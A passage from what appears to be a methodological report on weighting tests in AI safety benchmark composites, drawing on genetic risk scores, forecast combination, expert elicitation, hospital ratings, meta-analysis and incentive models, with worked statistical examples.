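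About 37,031 variants would pass that cut-off by chance if none had any effect, so the cut-off did very little to separate useful variants from useless ones. The score worked because thousands of variants had tiny effects and the consortium weighted each by its estimated effect. The consortium's simulations support this explanation. If only 100 variants had mattered, each with a larger effect, most would have passed at p < 0.01, and adding the rest would have made the score worse.

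The score also predicted schizophrenia in two other samples of European descent, explaining 3.2 and 2.3 percent of the variance, but only 0.4 percent in an African-American sample. It predicted bipolar disorder to some extent, but none of six non-psychiatric diseases. This is good evidence that non-significant components can carry real information, but they don't necessarily add up to a useful score, since 3 percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.17. The consortium considered the score of little value for predicting an individual's risk.

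How much such a score can explain depends on the number of variants $M$, the number of people $N$ and the share of variance $h^2$ that all the variants would explain if their effects were known. For independent variants, the expected share is

$$R^2 = h^2 \cdot \frac{h^2}{h^2 + M/N}$$

This is the square of the earlier approximation for estimated validity weights, with each squared standard error set to $1/N$. Suppose 60,000 variants could together explain half the variance. The score would explain 2.4 percent of the variance with weights estimated from 6,000 people, 17 percent with 60,000 people, and 42 percent with 600,000 people.

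For years the standard way to build these scores was pruning and thresholding. The geneticist drops variants that largely duplicate a more significant neighbour, then keeps those whose p-values are below a cut-off. Vilhjálmsson, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling Linkage Disequilibrium Increases Accuracy of Polygenic Risk Scores*, proposed a shrinkage method called LDpred as a replacement. It assumes that some fraction of the variants have effects drawn from a bell curve and that the rest have none. It then calculates each variant's expected effect from its estimate, the sample size and its correlations with neighbouring variants. If every variant has some effect, the weights are approximately

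$$w = \left(R + \frac{M}{N h^2} I\right)^{-1} c$$

This is the ridge formula from the discussion of shrinkage, with a target of zero and a penalty of $\lambda = M/(N h^2)$. The penalty rises with the number of components and falls with the amount of data.

LDpred explained 25.3 percent of the variance in schizophrenia in separate validation data, compared with 20.1 percent for pruning and thresholding, with weights estimated from tens of thousands of patients and controls. For multiple sclerosis, with 27,148 people, the figures were 12.0 and 9.8 percent. Vilhjálmsson and colleagues gave thresholding a fairly good chance by trying 13 cut-offs, from 0.00000001 to 1, and reporting the one that predicted best in the validation data. They tuned LDpred's fraction of active variants in the same way. Someone building a score with the cut-off fixed at 5 percent beforehand could at best have matched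 the thresholding result.

LDpred's advantage was less consistent in smaller samples. The team also tested it on seven diseases, with fewer than 2,000 patients for each and 2,867 shared controls. LDpred clearly did better than thresholding for three immune-related diseases and about the same for the other four. In simulations where only 1 percent or 0.1 percent of the variants mattered, methods that gave every variant some effect did poorly. Thresholding did better than these methods, second only to LDpred, for the same reason that removal helped the invented composite with ten worthless tests.

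Some of the team's scores for heart disease and type 2 diabetes were trained on fewer than 5,000 people from a single study and tested on other participants in that study. They predicted better than scores trained on more than 60,000 people from many studies, but their accuracy dropped substantially when the team applied them to a separate group of women. The same could happen to a safety composite if its builder estimates and checks the weights against a criterion from one developer's chat logs, then applies the composite to models in other products.

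In *A literature-derived benchmarking database for single-ancestry polygenic risk score construction methods*, Sebastian, Yu and Jin (2026) collected 26 papers with 531 comparisons on real data, covering 114 traits and 14 methods, and ranked the methods by how often each one beat the others. Thresholding came last. The top methods were LDpred2 (a later version of LDpred) and AnnoPred (which also uses biological knowledge about each variant). The result held in papers by the methods' own developers and in independent studies.

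The variant of LDpred2 that gives every component some effect also ranked near the bottom. So neither a hard cut-off nor shrinkage that rules out zero effects did well. The best methods allowed for components with no effect but did not use a significance test to identify them. *LDpred2* (Privé, Arbel and Vilhjálmsson, 2020) added an option that sets some effects to exactly zero, and it predicted about as well as the version that kept them all. The ranking by Sebastian and colleagues is limited because it counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, several comparisons may share data, and the order of the methods varied considerably from trait to trait.

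### Economic forecasts

Economists often have several forecasts of the same quantity, such as next quarter's inflation. The forecasts are the components, and the criterion is the figure the statistics office later publishes. From the forecasts' past errors, an economist can calculate the weights that would have minimised the error of the combined forecast. In practice, a simple average often does better.

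In 2004, James Stock and Mark Watson used the name "forecast combination puzzle" for the finding that simple averages of forecasts repeatedly beat more complicated methods. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes their comparison of weighting schemes, in which the best ones often adapted to the data little or not at all. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, also reports that simple averages keep winning.

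Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in the estimated weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, work out how that error enters. Take two unbiased forecasts, $y_1$ and $y_2$, with weights $w$ and $1 - w$, and let $w^*$ be the weight that gives the smallest error variance. If the economist has to estimate the weight, and the estimate is independent of the forecasts, the combination's variance increases by $\operatorname{var}(w)\operatorname{var}(y_1 - y_2)$. Equal weights avoid this cost but miss the best weight, which adds $(\tfrac{1}{2} - w^*)^2 \operatorname{var}(y_1 - y_2)$. For an estimate that is right on average, the difference between the two rules is therefore

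$$V_{\text{estimated}} - V_{\text{equal}} = \left[\operatorname{var}(w) - \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - w^*\right)^2\right] \operatorname{var}(y_1 - y_2)$$

Estimated weights beat equal weights only if their standard error is smaller than the distance between the best weight and one half. If the best weight is 0.6, an economist has to estimate it with a standard error below 0.1.

Claeskens and colleagues checked the theory with a simulation. They generated series in which each value depends on the previous two, and made one forecast from the latest value and another from the value before it. They estimated the weight from 30 observations and repeated the experiment a million times for each setting. The forecasts used the true parameters of the series, so any loss came from the weights alone. The table gives the error variance for five of their settings, where lower is better. The simplified weights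 depend only on how accurate each forecast has been and ignore the correlation between the two forecasts' errors.

| Average estimated weight on the first forecast | Equal weights | Simplified weights | Full estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 0.34 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 0.27 | 1.46 | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| 0.23 | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.19 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

In the second row, the best weights give one forecast about twice the weight of the other, yet equal weights still do better than the full estimated weights. The two methods tie in the third row, where the standard error of the weight is about 0.2 and the best weight differs from one half by about 0.23. In the last row, where the forecasts differ most in accuracy, estimated weights reduce the variance by about 16 percent.

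The simplified weights get most of the available gain when the forecasts differ and lose almost nothing when they don't. Smith and Wallis likewise recommend ignoring the correlations between errors when estimating weights. Validity weights are the closest equivalent in a safety composite because they also ignore overlap between tests. These findings are some evidence for preferring validity weights to regression weights in a small panel.

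Correlated errors can also make the best weights negative. According to Claeskens and colleagues, the less accurate of two forecasts gets a negative weight when the correlation between their errors exceeds the smaller error standard deviation divided by the larger. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, for example, the weight is negative for any correlation above 0.8. Claeskens and colleagues also show that a combination with estimated weights can do worse than one of the forecasts alone, which can't happen with the true best weights.

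*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes earlier work in which estimated weights were often further from the best weights than equal weights were. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) instead argues that the forecasting models themselves contain so much estimation error that it can hide even large differences due to the weights. If so, a standard statistical test may fail to detect that one set of weights is better. The simulation by Claeskens and colleagues can't show which explanation is right, because it excluded the forecasting models' own errors by design. It does show that estimating a single weight from 30 observations can make the combined forecast 3 or 4 percent worse.

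The advantage of simple averages may also be small. Smith and Wallis re-examined one of Stock and Watson's applications and concluded that the average's gain in accuracy was too small to matter in practice. Still, equal weights rarely make a forecast much worse.

### Expert judgement

Engineers and regulators sometimes need a number that nobody can measure in time, such as how often a rare type of valve fails. They ask several experts and combine the answers. Roger Cooke's 1991 classical model weights the experts by their performance on test questions and gives no weight to those who score below a cut-off.

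The components are the experts, usually somewhere between five and 15. Each gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every unknown quantity, and does the same for about ten seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the true answers fall below the 5th percentile 5 percent of the time, between the 5th and the 50th 45 percent of the time, and likewise in the upper half. If $p_i$ are these expected shares and $s_i$ are the observed shares over $N$ seed questions, the expert's calibration score is

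$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

The calibration score $C$ is the p-value of a test of the hypothesis that the expert is well calibrated. The model also calculates an information score $I$, which is higher when the expert gives narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to $C \times I$ if $C$ is at least the cutoff $\alpha$, and zero otherwise.

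Three invented experts with ten seed questions each show how strongly the weights react to a few answers.

| Expert | Answers below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The first two experts differ on only one question, but if their ranges are equally narrow, the first gets more than two and a half times the weight of the second. The third is badly overconfident, with six of ten answers outside the 90 percent ranges, and would get no weight under any conventional cut-off.

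This resembles the significance rule, but Cooke's model removes an expert only when the data show poor calibration, so an expert with few seed questions tends to stay. The significance rule keeps a test only when the data show that it is valid, so it removes most tests when the panel is small. Cooke's cut-off still sometimes leaves only one or two experts, because the analyst usually picks the value of $\alpha$ that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

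It also means that the same seed questions are used to set the weights and to test them. Robert Clemen criticised this in 2008. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Cooke objected that this test is biased against his model, because leaving out a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight for that question.

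In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tried a different split on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights using 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when scored on the same questions used to set them, and in 26 when scored on the held-out questions. That is far more than chance would produce, and it largely answers Clemen's doubt.

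The remaining dispute is about how to measure success. The score that Colson and Cooke used multiplies statistical accuracy by information. On the held-out questions, performance weights had about three quarters of the statistical accuracy of equal weights, but about twice the information. Someone who mainly fears false confidence could reasonably prefer equal weights on the same evidence. A buyer who uses a safety score to rule out dangerous models is in a similar position.

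### US hospital star ratings

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a US government agency, began publishing an overall rating of one to five stars for each hospital in 2016. The rating combined several dozen measures, such as death rates, infections and patients' opinions, which CMS sorted into seven groups. CMS set the groups' weights by judgement, giving 22 percent each to mortality, safety, readmissions and patient experience, and 4 percent each to the other three.

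Within each group, a statistical model set the weights. It treated a hospital's result $x_{hk}$ on measure $k$ as a reflection of one hidden quality $\alpha_h$:

$$x_{hk} = \mu_k + \gamma_k \alpha_h + \varepsilon_{hk}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average result and $\varepsilon_{hk}$ is noise. The loading $\gamma_k$ reflects how closely the measure follows the hidden quality, and measures with high loadings had the most influence on the group score. The model inferred the loadings from the correlations among the measures, without an outside criterion, so a measure had more influence when it correlated more strongly with others in its group.

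Before a planned release in July 2018, CMS sent hospitals a preview of their new ratings. Most of the influence in the eight-measure safety group had moved from a composite of in-hospital complications to the complication rate after hip and knee replacements. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago fell from five stars to three in the preview. After hospitals complained, CMS postponed the release.

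The instability arose even with CMS's data on thousands of hospitals, because the safety measures had little in common. A model with one hidden quality gives most of the weight to whichever few measures happen to correlate most with one another. With 3,000 hospitals, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.02, so if two pairs of measures correlate almost equally, a new year of data can easily change which pair dominates. An AI safety composite could have the same problem. Desai and colleagues found that bias benchmarks barely correlate with one another, so a single-factor model of bias might give most of the weight to two tests with the same format.

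In 2021, CMS replaced the model with a simple average of the standardised measures in each group. It also merged the three small groups into one, which left five, and began comparing hospitals with others that report a similar number of groups. Equal weights made it easier for a hospital to work out how a change in one measure would affect its score. But because CMS changed several things at once, comparing ratings from before and after 2021 doesn't isolate the effect of equal weights. There is also no criterion for deciding which version rated hospitals more accurately. The case for the change is that the new weights are stable and easy to explain.

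### Quality scores in meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines several clinical trials into one estimate of a treatment's effect. The trials are the components, often fewer than 20, and some are poorly done. Reviewers have tried scoring each trial's quality and giving low-scoring trials less weight. They have no criterion for setting the weights, because they don't know the true effect.

In 1999, Peter Jüni and colleagues showed that a reviewer's conclusion about a treatment can depend on which scale they use to rate the quality of trials. They took 17 trials that compared two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery, and rated them with 25 published scales. On six of the scales, the low-quality trials favoured the newer drug and the high-quality trials found no difference. On another seven, only the high-quality trials favoured the newer drug. On the remaining 12,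 low-quality and high-quality trials had similar results.

The total scores did not predict the trials' results, but one feature did. When the people judging outcomes knew which drug each patient had received, trials exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by about 35 percent on average. The interval ran from 1 to 57 percent, and with 17 trials and several features examined, chance could have produced this finding. Still, it illustrates how a total score can hide a flaw by averaging it with features that don't matter.

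Sander Greenland and Keith O'Rourke argued in 2001 that quality weights would be a problem even if the scale measured quality perfectly. A flawed trial may be biased as well as noisy, and giving it less weight reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose a treatment has no effect. Five good trials estimate this correctly on average, five poor ones are off by 0.4 on average, and every trial has a standard error of 0.3.

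| Treatment of the five poor trials | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Half weight | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Excluded | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

More trials of both kinds would shrink the standard errors but not the bias in the first two rows. If the poor trials were off by only 0.1, however, the total errors would be 0.107, 0.105 and 0.134, and excluding those trials would be the worst choice. Greenland and O'Rourke therefore preferred to model how each feature of a trial affects its result, but that requires more trials than most reviews have.

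Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, advises its reviewers not to give trials a total quality score or weight them by quality. Under its handbook, reviewers judge specific sources of bias in each trial. They can then restrict the main analysis to trials at low risk of bias, or report results separately for different levels of risk. They should choose the approach in the review's protocol, before they know the results.

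A component test can be biased in the same sense. If a judge model marks one developer's phrasing as safe regardless of content, the test gives that developer's models an advantage. Halving the test's weight halves the advantage, but adding test items doesn't change it. Such bias, like the faulty scoring in R-Judge, is a reason to repair or remove a test regardless of its estimated validity.

### Conditions that separate the outcomes

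The five fields differed in what data they had for setting weights, how their components overlapped, and whether they had a criterion.

| Field | Data for setting the weights | Criterion | Approach with the better record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic risk scores | Thousands to tens of thousands of people | Diagnosis | Shrinkage that allows for zero effects |
| Economic forecasts | Past forecast errors, 30 in the simulation | Published figures | Equal weights, unless the forecasts differ greatly in accuracy |
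| Expert judgement | About ten seed questions | Known answers | Performance weights, if narrow ranges count as success |
| Hospital ratings | Thousands of hospitals | None | Equal weights within groups, for stability |
| Meta-analysis | Often fewer than 20 trials | None | Exclusion or separate analysis by criteria set beforehand |

Having a criterion matters most. Researchers who had one could test weights on new cases and find out when they helped. Without one, CMS could not get stable weights even with data from thousands of hospitals, and 25 quality scales gave conflicting answers about the same trials. Most safety composites also lack a criterion, so they most resemble hospital ratings and meta-analysis. As a partial remedy, Cooke's seed questions suggest checking tests on models whose behaviour is already known, such as the altered copies that Gautam and colleagues used.

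Safety composites don't have enough data per component either. Williams and colleagues had a criterion from real use for only four models. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models without such a criterion, and even 53 is fewer than Dawes's rule of thumb requires for five tests. The genetic scores don't show that a safety composite could manage with so little data, even though they had fewer people than variants. Geneticists accept a score that explains 3 percent of the variance as a scientific finding, and they needed tens of thousands of people to reach 25 percent. They could also use their many thousands of variants to estimate how many had any effect, which isn't possible with five tests.

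Safety testers can measure the overlap between tests more easily than the tests' validity, because measuring overlap doesn't require a criterion. LDpred takes the correlations between variants from a separate reference group, and a builder could likewise estimate the correlations between tests from every model that has taken them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, for example, had results for 192 models. With that many models, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.07, compared with 0.23 for a panel of 20, though it would be larger if many of the models were related. The reference models must also resemble the ones the composite will rank. Vilhjálmsson and colleagues found that a poorly matched reference group did as much harm as one that was too small, so correlations among old or very small models may mislead a builder ranking frontier systems.

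Equal weights also require the builder to know which direction is better for each component. An economist knows that every forecast estimates the same number, and CMS knows that fewer infections are better. Geneticists don't know in advance which version of a variant raises the risk of schizophrenia, so they need data before they can build even an equal-weight score. Most safety tests appear to meet this condition, though this is less certain for tests that reward refusing borderline requests.

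## What a low weight or a removal does to coverage and to developers' incentives

In a formative composite, a test may have a low validity coefficient only because its hazard rarely appears in the criterion. Giving the test less weight or removing it can then improve the forecast while leaving the hazard almost unexamined. It also gives developers less incentive to work on the hazard.

### Safety tests that measure different things

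*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found three factors in its eight benchmarks that together explain 77 percent of the variance between the models' abilities. A single factor explains 47 percent, and two explain 69 percent. This analysis used the 134 models with complete data.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlation with refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (refusing harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard, in reverse (answering harmless ones) | – |
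| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions); Do-Not-Answer (refusing harmful requests) | 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench (refusing harmful requests); Health-ORSC (health requests) | 0.65 |

If a builder validated these benchmarks against a criterion that depended only on refusal strictness, a pure test of truthfulness would have a coefficient near zero, however well it measured truthfulness. The significance rule would nearly always remove it.

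The factors' names are only rough labels. For example, Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, falls under the truthfulness factor. The number of factors is also uncertain, and the study treats only the existence of at least two as firmly established.

Averaging such tests can go wrong, as it does with OR-Bench-Hard, which gives a model points for answering harmless requests that look harmful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, so the average correlation among the three is −0.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard's scores raises that average to 0.78. With the reversal, 25 well-chosen items reproduced the full composite's ranking of held-out models with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.79 without it.

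The reversed composite is more consistent because refusing harmless requests also raises a model's score. It is therefore a good measure of strictness, which few buyers want for its own sake. In the original direction, the three results largely cancel out. The published correlations imply that OR-Bench-Hard would correlate at about −0.3 with an equally weighted composite that includes it. Models that refuse fewer harmless requests would therefore tend to rank lower, even though a third of the weight counts in their favour. To choose a direction, the builder has to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, which can't be settled with statistics.

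None of this is evidence about harm in real use. Without an outside criterion, we can't tell whether refusal strictness accounts for most of that harm or very little of it.

Overlap between tests of the same hazard is easier to deal with. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed benchmark data from Ren and colleagues and found very low correlations between many of the safety tests, but clear correlations among three jailbreak tests. It averaged those three into a single score so that jailbreaks would count once.

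### A removal that hides a failing model

In the earlier example, four uncorrelated tests had true validity coefficients of 0.6 (A), 0.4 (B), 0.3 (C) and 0.1 (D). Suppose that A, B and C cover common kinds of misbehaviour, that D is the only test of whether a model helps with chemical weapons, and that the criterion is the number of incidents per million conversations. Removing D raises the validity of an equally weighted composite from 0.70 to 0.75.

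On each of A, B and C, the average model passes 80 percent of the items, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On D, the average is 96 percent and the standard deviation is 4 points. Two models, P and Q, get these results:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on each of A, B and C | 88% (+0.8) | 84% (+0.4) |
| Pass rate on D | 84% (−3.0) | 97.6% (+0.4) |
| Composite with all four tests, equal weights | −0.15 | +0.40 |
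| Composite without D | +0.80 | +0.40 |

Removing D moves P from well below Q to well above it, and the criterion supports the new order. Suppose P causes 200 ordinary incidents per million conversations and Q causes 300, and one conversation in a million is a request for help with a chemical weapon. If both models behave as they did on the test, P gives that help 0.16 times per million conversations and Q gives it 0.024 times. The totals are 200.16 and 300.02, so P looks much safer.

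Suppose one case of help with a chemical weapon does as much harm as 10,000 ordinary incidents. The total harm is then 1,800 units for P and 540 for Q. D has a low validity coefficient because the criterion counts every incident equally, and D can predict only a tiny fraction of them.

Validity weights don't solve the problem, because they give D 7 percent of the weight and P still ranks above Q, by 0.53 to 0.40. Q would rank above P only if D had more than about 10.5 percent.

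Equal weights happen to put these two models in the right order, but no weighted average can guarantee that. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof. In any weighted average of scores between 0 and 1, if the critical test has weight $w$, a system that scores 0 on that test and 1 on every other test gets $1 - w$. A system that scores $b$ on every test gets $b$, so it ranks below the first system whenever $b$ is less than $1 - w$. For example, if the critical test has a weight of 0.25, a system that fails it completely can still get 0.75 and rank above a system that scores 0.7 on every test.

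### Keeping a hazard in the assessment

One remedy is to judge validity hazard by hazard. The builder first gives each hazard $h$ a weight $W_h$ that reflects how much harm it could do. Validity then only divides that weight among the tests of the hazard:

$$w_{hk} = W_h \cdot \frac{r_{hk}}{\sum_j r_{hj}}$$

Here $r_{hk}$ is the correlation between test $k$ and a criterion for that hazard alone. D is the only test of its hazard, so it keeps the hazard's whole weight regardless of how D correlates with the overall incident count.

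The builder still needs evidence that D measures its hazard, which is hard to get when the hazard is rare. Ten million conversations would contain only about ten requests for help with chemical weapons, and P would have a 17 percent chance of refusing all ten. The builder would probably have to rely on substitutes, such as attacks by experts or the altered copies of models that Gautam and colleagues used.

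Severity weights are also scarce. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and just 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. For their own trial benchmark, on mental-health conversations with American teenagers, they took four levels from a clinical assessment tool and consulted experts to set the weights at 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

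A minimum pass mark is simpler. A model must reach the mark on each critical test before the composite ranks it. The financial-documents study recommends this order, and *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models' advice in industrial settings, also separates its eligibility checks from its overall score. With a mark of 95 percent on D, P fails and Q passes, and the builder can still leave D out of the average.

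A pass mark will misclassify some models whose true pass rates are close to it. If D has 200 items, a model whose true pass rate is 94 percent will reach the mark about a third of the time. Q, at 97.6 percent, has about a 1 percent chance of failing by chance alone. With ten such tests for ten hazards, a model as good as Q on all of them would have about a 10 percent chance of failing at least one. The builder should therefore decide in advance when a model may retake a test, and use new items for the retake.

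Some builders instead change how they combine the scores. A geometric mean multiplies the scores, each raised to the power of its weight:

$$G = x_1^{w_1} x_2^{w_2} \cdots x_K^{w_K}$$

A score near zero then drags down the whole result. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which concerns the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, uses a geometric mean to combine a safety score with a measure of capability. A stricter rule takes the lowest score as the composite. Here is how each rule treats the two models in the example:

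| Rule | Model P | Model Q | Safer according to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity weights | +0.53 | +0.40 | P |
| D removed | +0.80 | +0.40 | P |
| Equal weights | −0.15 | +0.40 | Q |
| Geometric mean of pass rates | 0.870 | 0.872 | Q, barely |
| Lowest pass rate | 0.84 | 0.84 | tie |
| Lowest standardised result | −3.0 | +0.4 | Q |
| Pass mark of 95% on D | fails | passes | Q |

The geometric mean hardly helps, because it mainly penalizes scores near zero, and for a grave hazard the difference between 84 and 98 percent can matter. Using the lowest pass rate also fails, because it treats 84 percent on D, where most models do much better, as equal to 84 percent on A, where it is a good result.

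The lowest standardised result does separate the models, but it is sensitive to noise. If four tests have the same true score and the same standard error, the lowest result will be one standard error too low on average. With ten tests it will be about one and a half standard errors too low, so adding tests makes every model look worse. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) adds that a minimum depends on a single component, and that the usual method of calculating its margin of error fails when two components tie.

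The choice of rule can also change what a study finds. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) scores how well models answer, or decline to answer, when their sources conflict. One model improved at deciding when to refuse, but a plain average of four components almost completely hid the improvement, while two averages that penalise imbalance showed it. One of those two is also flawed because it would still give 0.4 out of 1 to a model with perfect refusal decisions and no usable answers.

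A builder can also replace a weak test and keep the hazard's weight. This is the best remedy when the hazard matters and the problem is in the prompts or the judge, but it requires running older models on the new test before comparing them with newer ones.

When no acceptable test exists for a hazard, the builder can list the hazard beside the composite without a score, so the gap is visible. *Yuvion LLM* (2026) does something similar for "Spam & Flooding", a category whose labels the developers considered much more ambiguous than those of the other categories. It reports the safety average with and without that category, so readers can see how much the exclusion changes the result.

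### Tests that only appear to cover a hazard

Keeping a bad test can be worse than having none. Suppose D contains only questions about a few famous nerve agents, and every developer has trained its models to refuse questions that name them. A buyer who sees "chemical weapons: 98 percent" may stop looking, but might have commissioned a proper test if the row had been empty. Yu and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results can create a false sense of security.

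This is a good reason to remove a test known to miss its own hazard. But a low correlation with a count of all incidents isn't evidence that a test misses its hazard. The builder needs evidence about the hazard itself, such as an expert review of the prompts.

A failure is also stronger evidence than a pass. If P gives working instructions in reply to 16 percent of D's requests, it has shown the dangerous behaviour, and nobody needs a correlation across models to confirm it. Q's 97.6 percent is much weaker evidence of safety, because a skilled attacker might ask in other ways. A test of unproven validity can therefore be used to flag dangerous behaviour, through a pass mark or a separate result, without raising any model's average. Someone has to check that the failures are real, since a judge model may mistake harmless chemistry for working instructions. If neither a pass nor a failure is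 good evidence, the test should be removed and the gap in coverage disclosed.

### Weights that account for developers' effort

A published score also influences what developers work on. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) adapt a model from economics to work out which weights would lead a developer to do the most good. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom created the original model to study how an employer should pay for work with several parts. Some of the symbols in the model had different meanings in earlier formulas.

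| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a$ | the lab's effort on each activity, such as pretraining or fine-tuning |
| $y$ | the model's results on the benchmark items |
| $A$ | how much each activity improves each result |
| $C$ | the cost of effort, which totals $\frac{1}{2}a'Ca$ |
| $\Sigma$ | the variances and covariances of the noise in the results |
| $r$ | how strongly the lab dislikes risk |
| $w$ | how much society values a gain on each item |
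| $v$ | the weight of each item in the published score |
| $M$ | improvability, equal to $AC^{-1}A'$ |

The results are $y = Aa + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise, and the published score is $v'y$. The lab wants a high score but dislikes effort and uncertainty, so it chooses $a$ to maximise

$$v'Aa - \tfrac{1}{2}a'Ca - \tfrac{r}{2}v'\Sigma v$$

The last term doesn't depend on effort. At the lab's best choice, the reward for a little more effort equals its cost, so $A'v = Ca$ and therefore $a^* = C^{-1}A'v$. This effort produces expected results of $Mv$ and costs $\frac{1}{2}v'Mv$. The designer of the benchmark then chooses $v$ to maximise the value of those results minus the cost and the burden of risk:

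$$w'Mv - \tfrac{1}{2}v'Mv - \tfrac{r}{2}v'\Sigma v$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(M + r\Sigma)v = Mw$, so the best weights are

$$v^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1}Mw$$

With one item and one activity, improvability is a single number $x$ and the noise variance is a single number $s$. The formula becomes

$$v^* = \frac{xw}{x + rs}$$

If the lab doesn't mind risk ($r = 0$), the weight equals the item's value to society. Otherwise the weight is lower, and it falls further if the test is noisy or improvement is expensive. The table uses invented numbers with $r = 1$.

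| Test | Value $w$ | Improvability $x$ | Noise $s$ | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common hazard | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Common hazard, noisier test | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Common hazard, hard to improve | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Grave hazard, hard to improve | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.86 |

Suppose a composite contains only the tests in the first and last rows, with validity coefficients of 0.6 and 0.1, and no activity improves both. Under validity weights, the grave hazard gets 14 percent of the total. Under incentive weights it gets 78 percent, because those weights depend on how much good an improvement does. The formula for incentive weights doesn't include validity coefficients because they describe how existing models differ.

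There is another reason why raising a score may not improve the outcome it predicts. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) explains, using credit scores as an example, that raising a score improves the outcome only if the things people change to raise it cause the outcome. A high score on a safety test that tracks general capability may predict few incidents, but a developer who trains specifically for the test may not prevent any.

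The formula can also give a grave hazard little weight if nobody knows how to reduce it. With $x = 0.01$, the weight in the last row falls to about 0.2. A low weight makes sense for directing effort, but a buyer still needs to know about the hazard, which a pass mark or a separate result can show.

The derivation assumes a single lab, results that rise linearly with effort, quadratic costs and noise that effort can't change. Haupt and colleagues relax some of these assumptions. With curved relations, the best weights still satisfy an equation of the same form, but $M$ then depends on the weights, and the equation may have several solutions. With two identical labs competing for a prize, a different constant replaces $r$. The designer also has to know how society values each item, which is the hardest input to obtain.

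Their data don't provide weights for a safety composite. They examined questions from capability benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag, and took each question's value from a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to do. They estimated improvability on models with 4 billion parameters and noise on models with 410 million, both far smaller than current frontier systems. They ranked questions separately on value, improvability and noise, and did not calculate $v^*$. They acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out effects on safety.

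### What happens to a measure that stops counting

In this model, the score gives developers no direct reason to work on a test with no weight. Its result can still improve if work rewarded by other tests also helps it. If A has a weight of 1 and D has none, D's expected gain is the entry of $M$ that links the two tests. D would be expected to improve by half a point if that entry is 0.5 and to stay the same if it is zero. If the entry is negative, D would be expected to get worse, as might happen with a test of needless refusals when the score rewards strictness.

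A large real-world comparison is the UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework, which from 2004 paid general practices for meeting targets, such as checking the feet of patients with diabetes. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. One year after payments stopped for 31 indicators, recorded performance was a median of 10.7 percentage points below the earlier trend, and after three years it was 12.8 points below. For 19 indicators that the scheme had never rewarded, performance stayed on trend in the first year after the scheme began and was 1.9 points below trend after three years.

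Scotland ended the primary care incentive scheme in 2016 and England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two countries on 16 indicators. Relative to England, Scotland did significantly worse on 12 of them after one year and on 10 after three. The gap for diabetic foot checks reached 22.8 points.

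Morales and colleagues also describe an earlier study that found no decline in eight indicators after payments for them ended. Seven of the eight were steps doctors still had to take to meet another target that was paid. For example, practices no longer earned money for measuring heart patients' blood pressure, but they still earned money for controlling it. This fits the model, because the same activity served both indicators.

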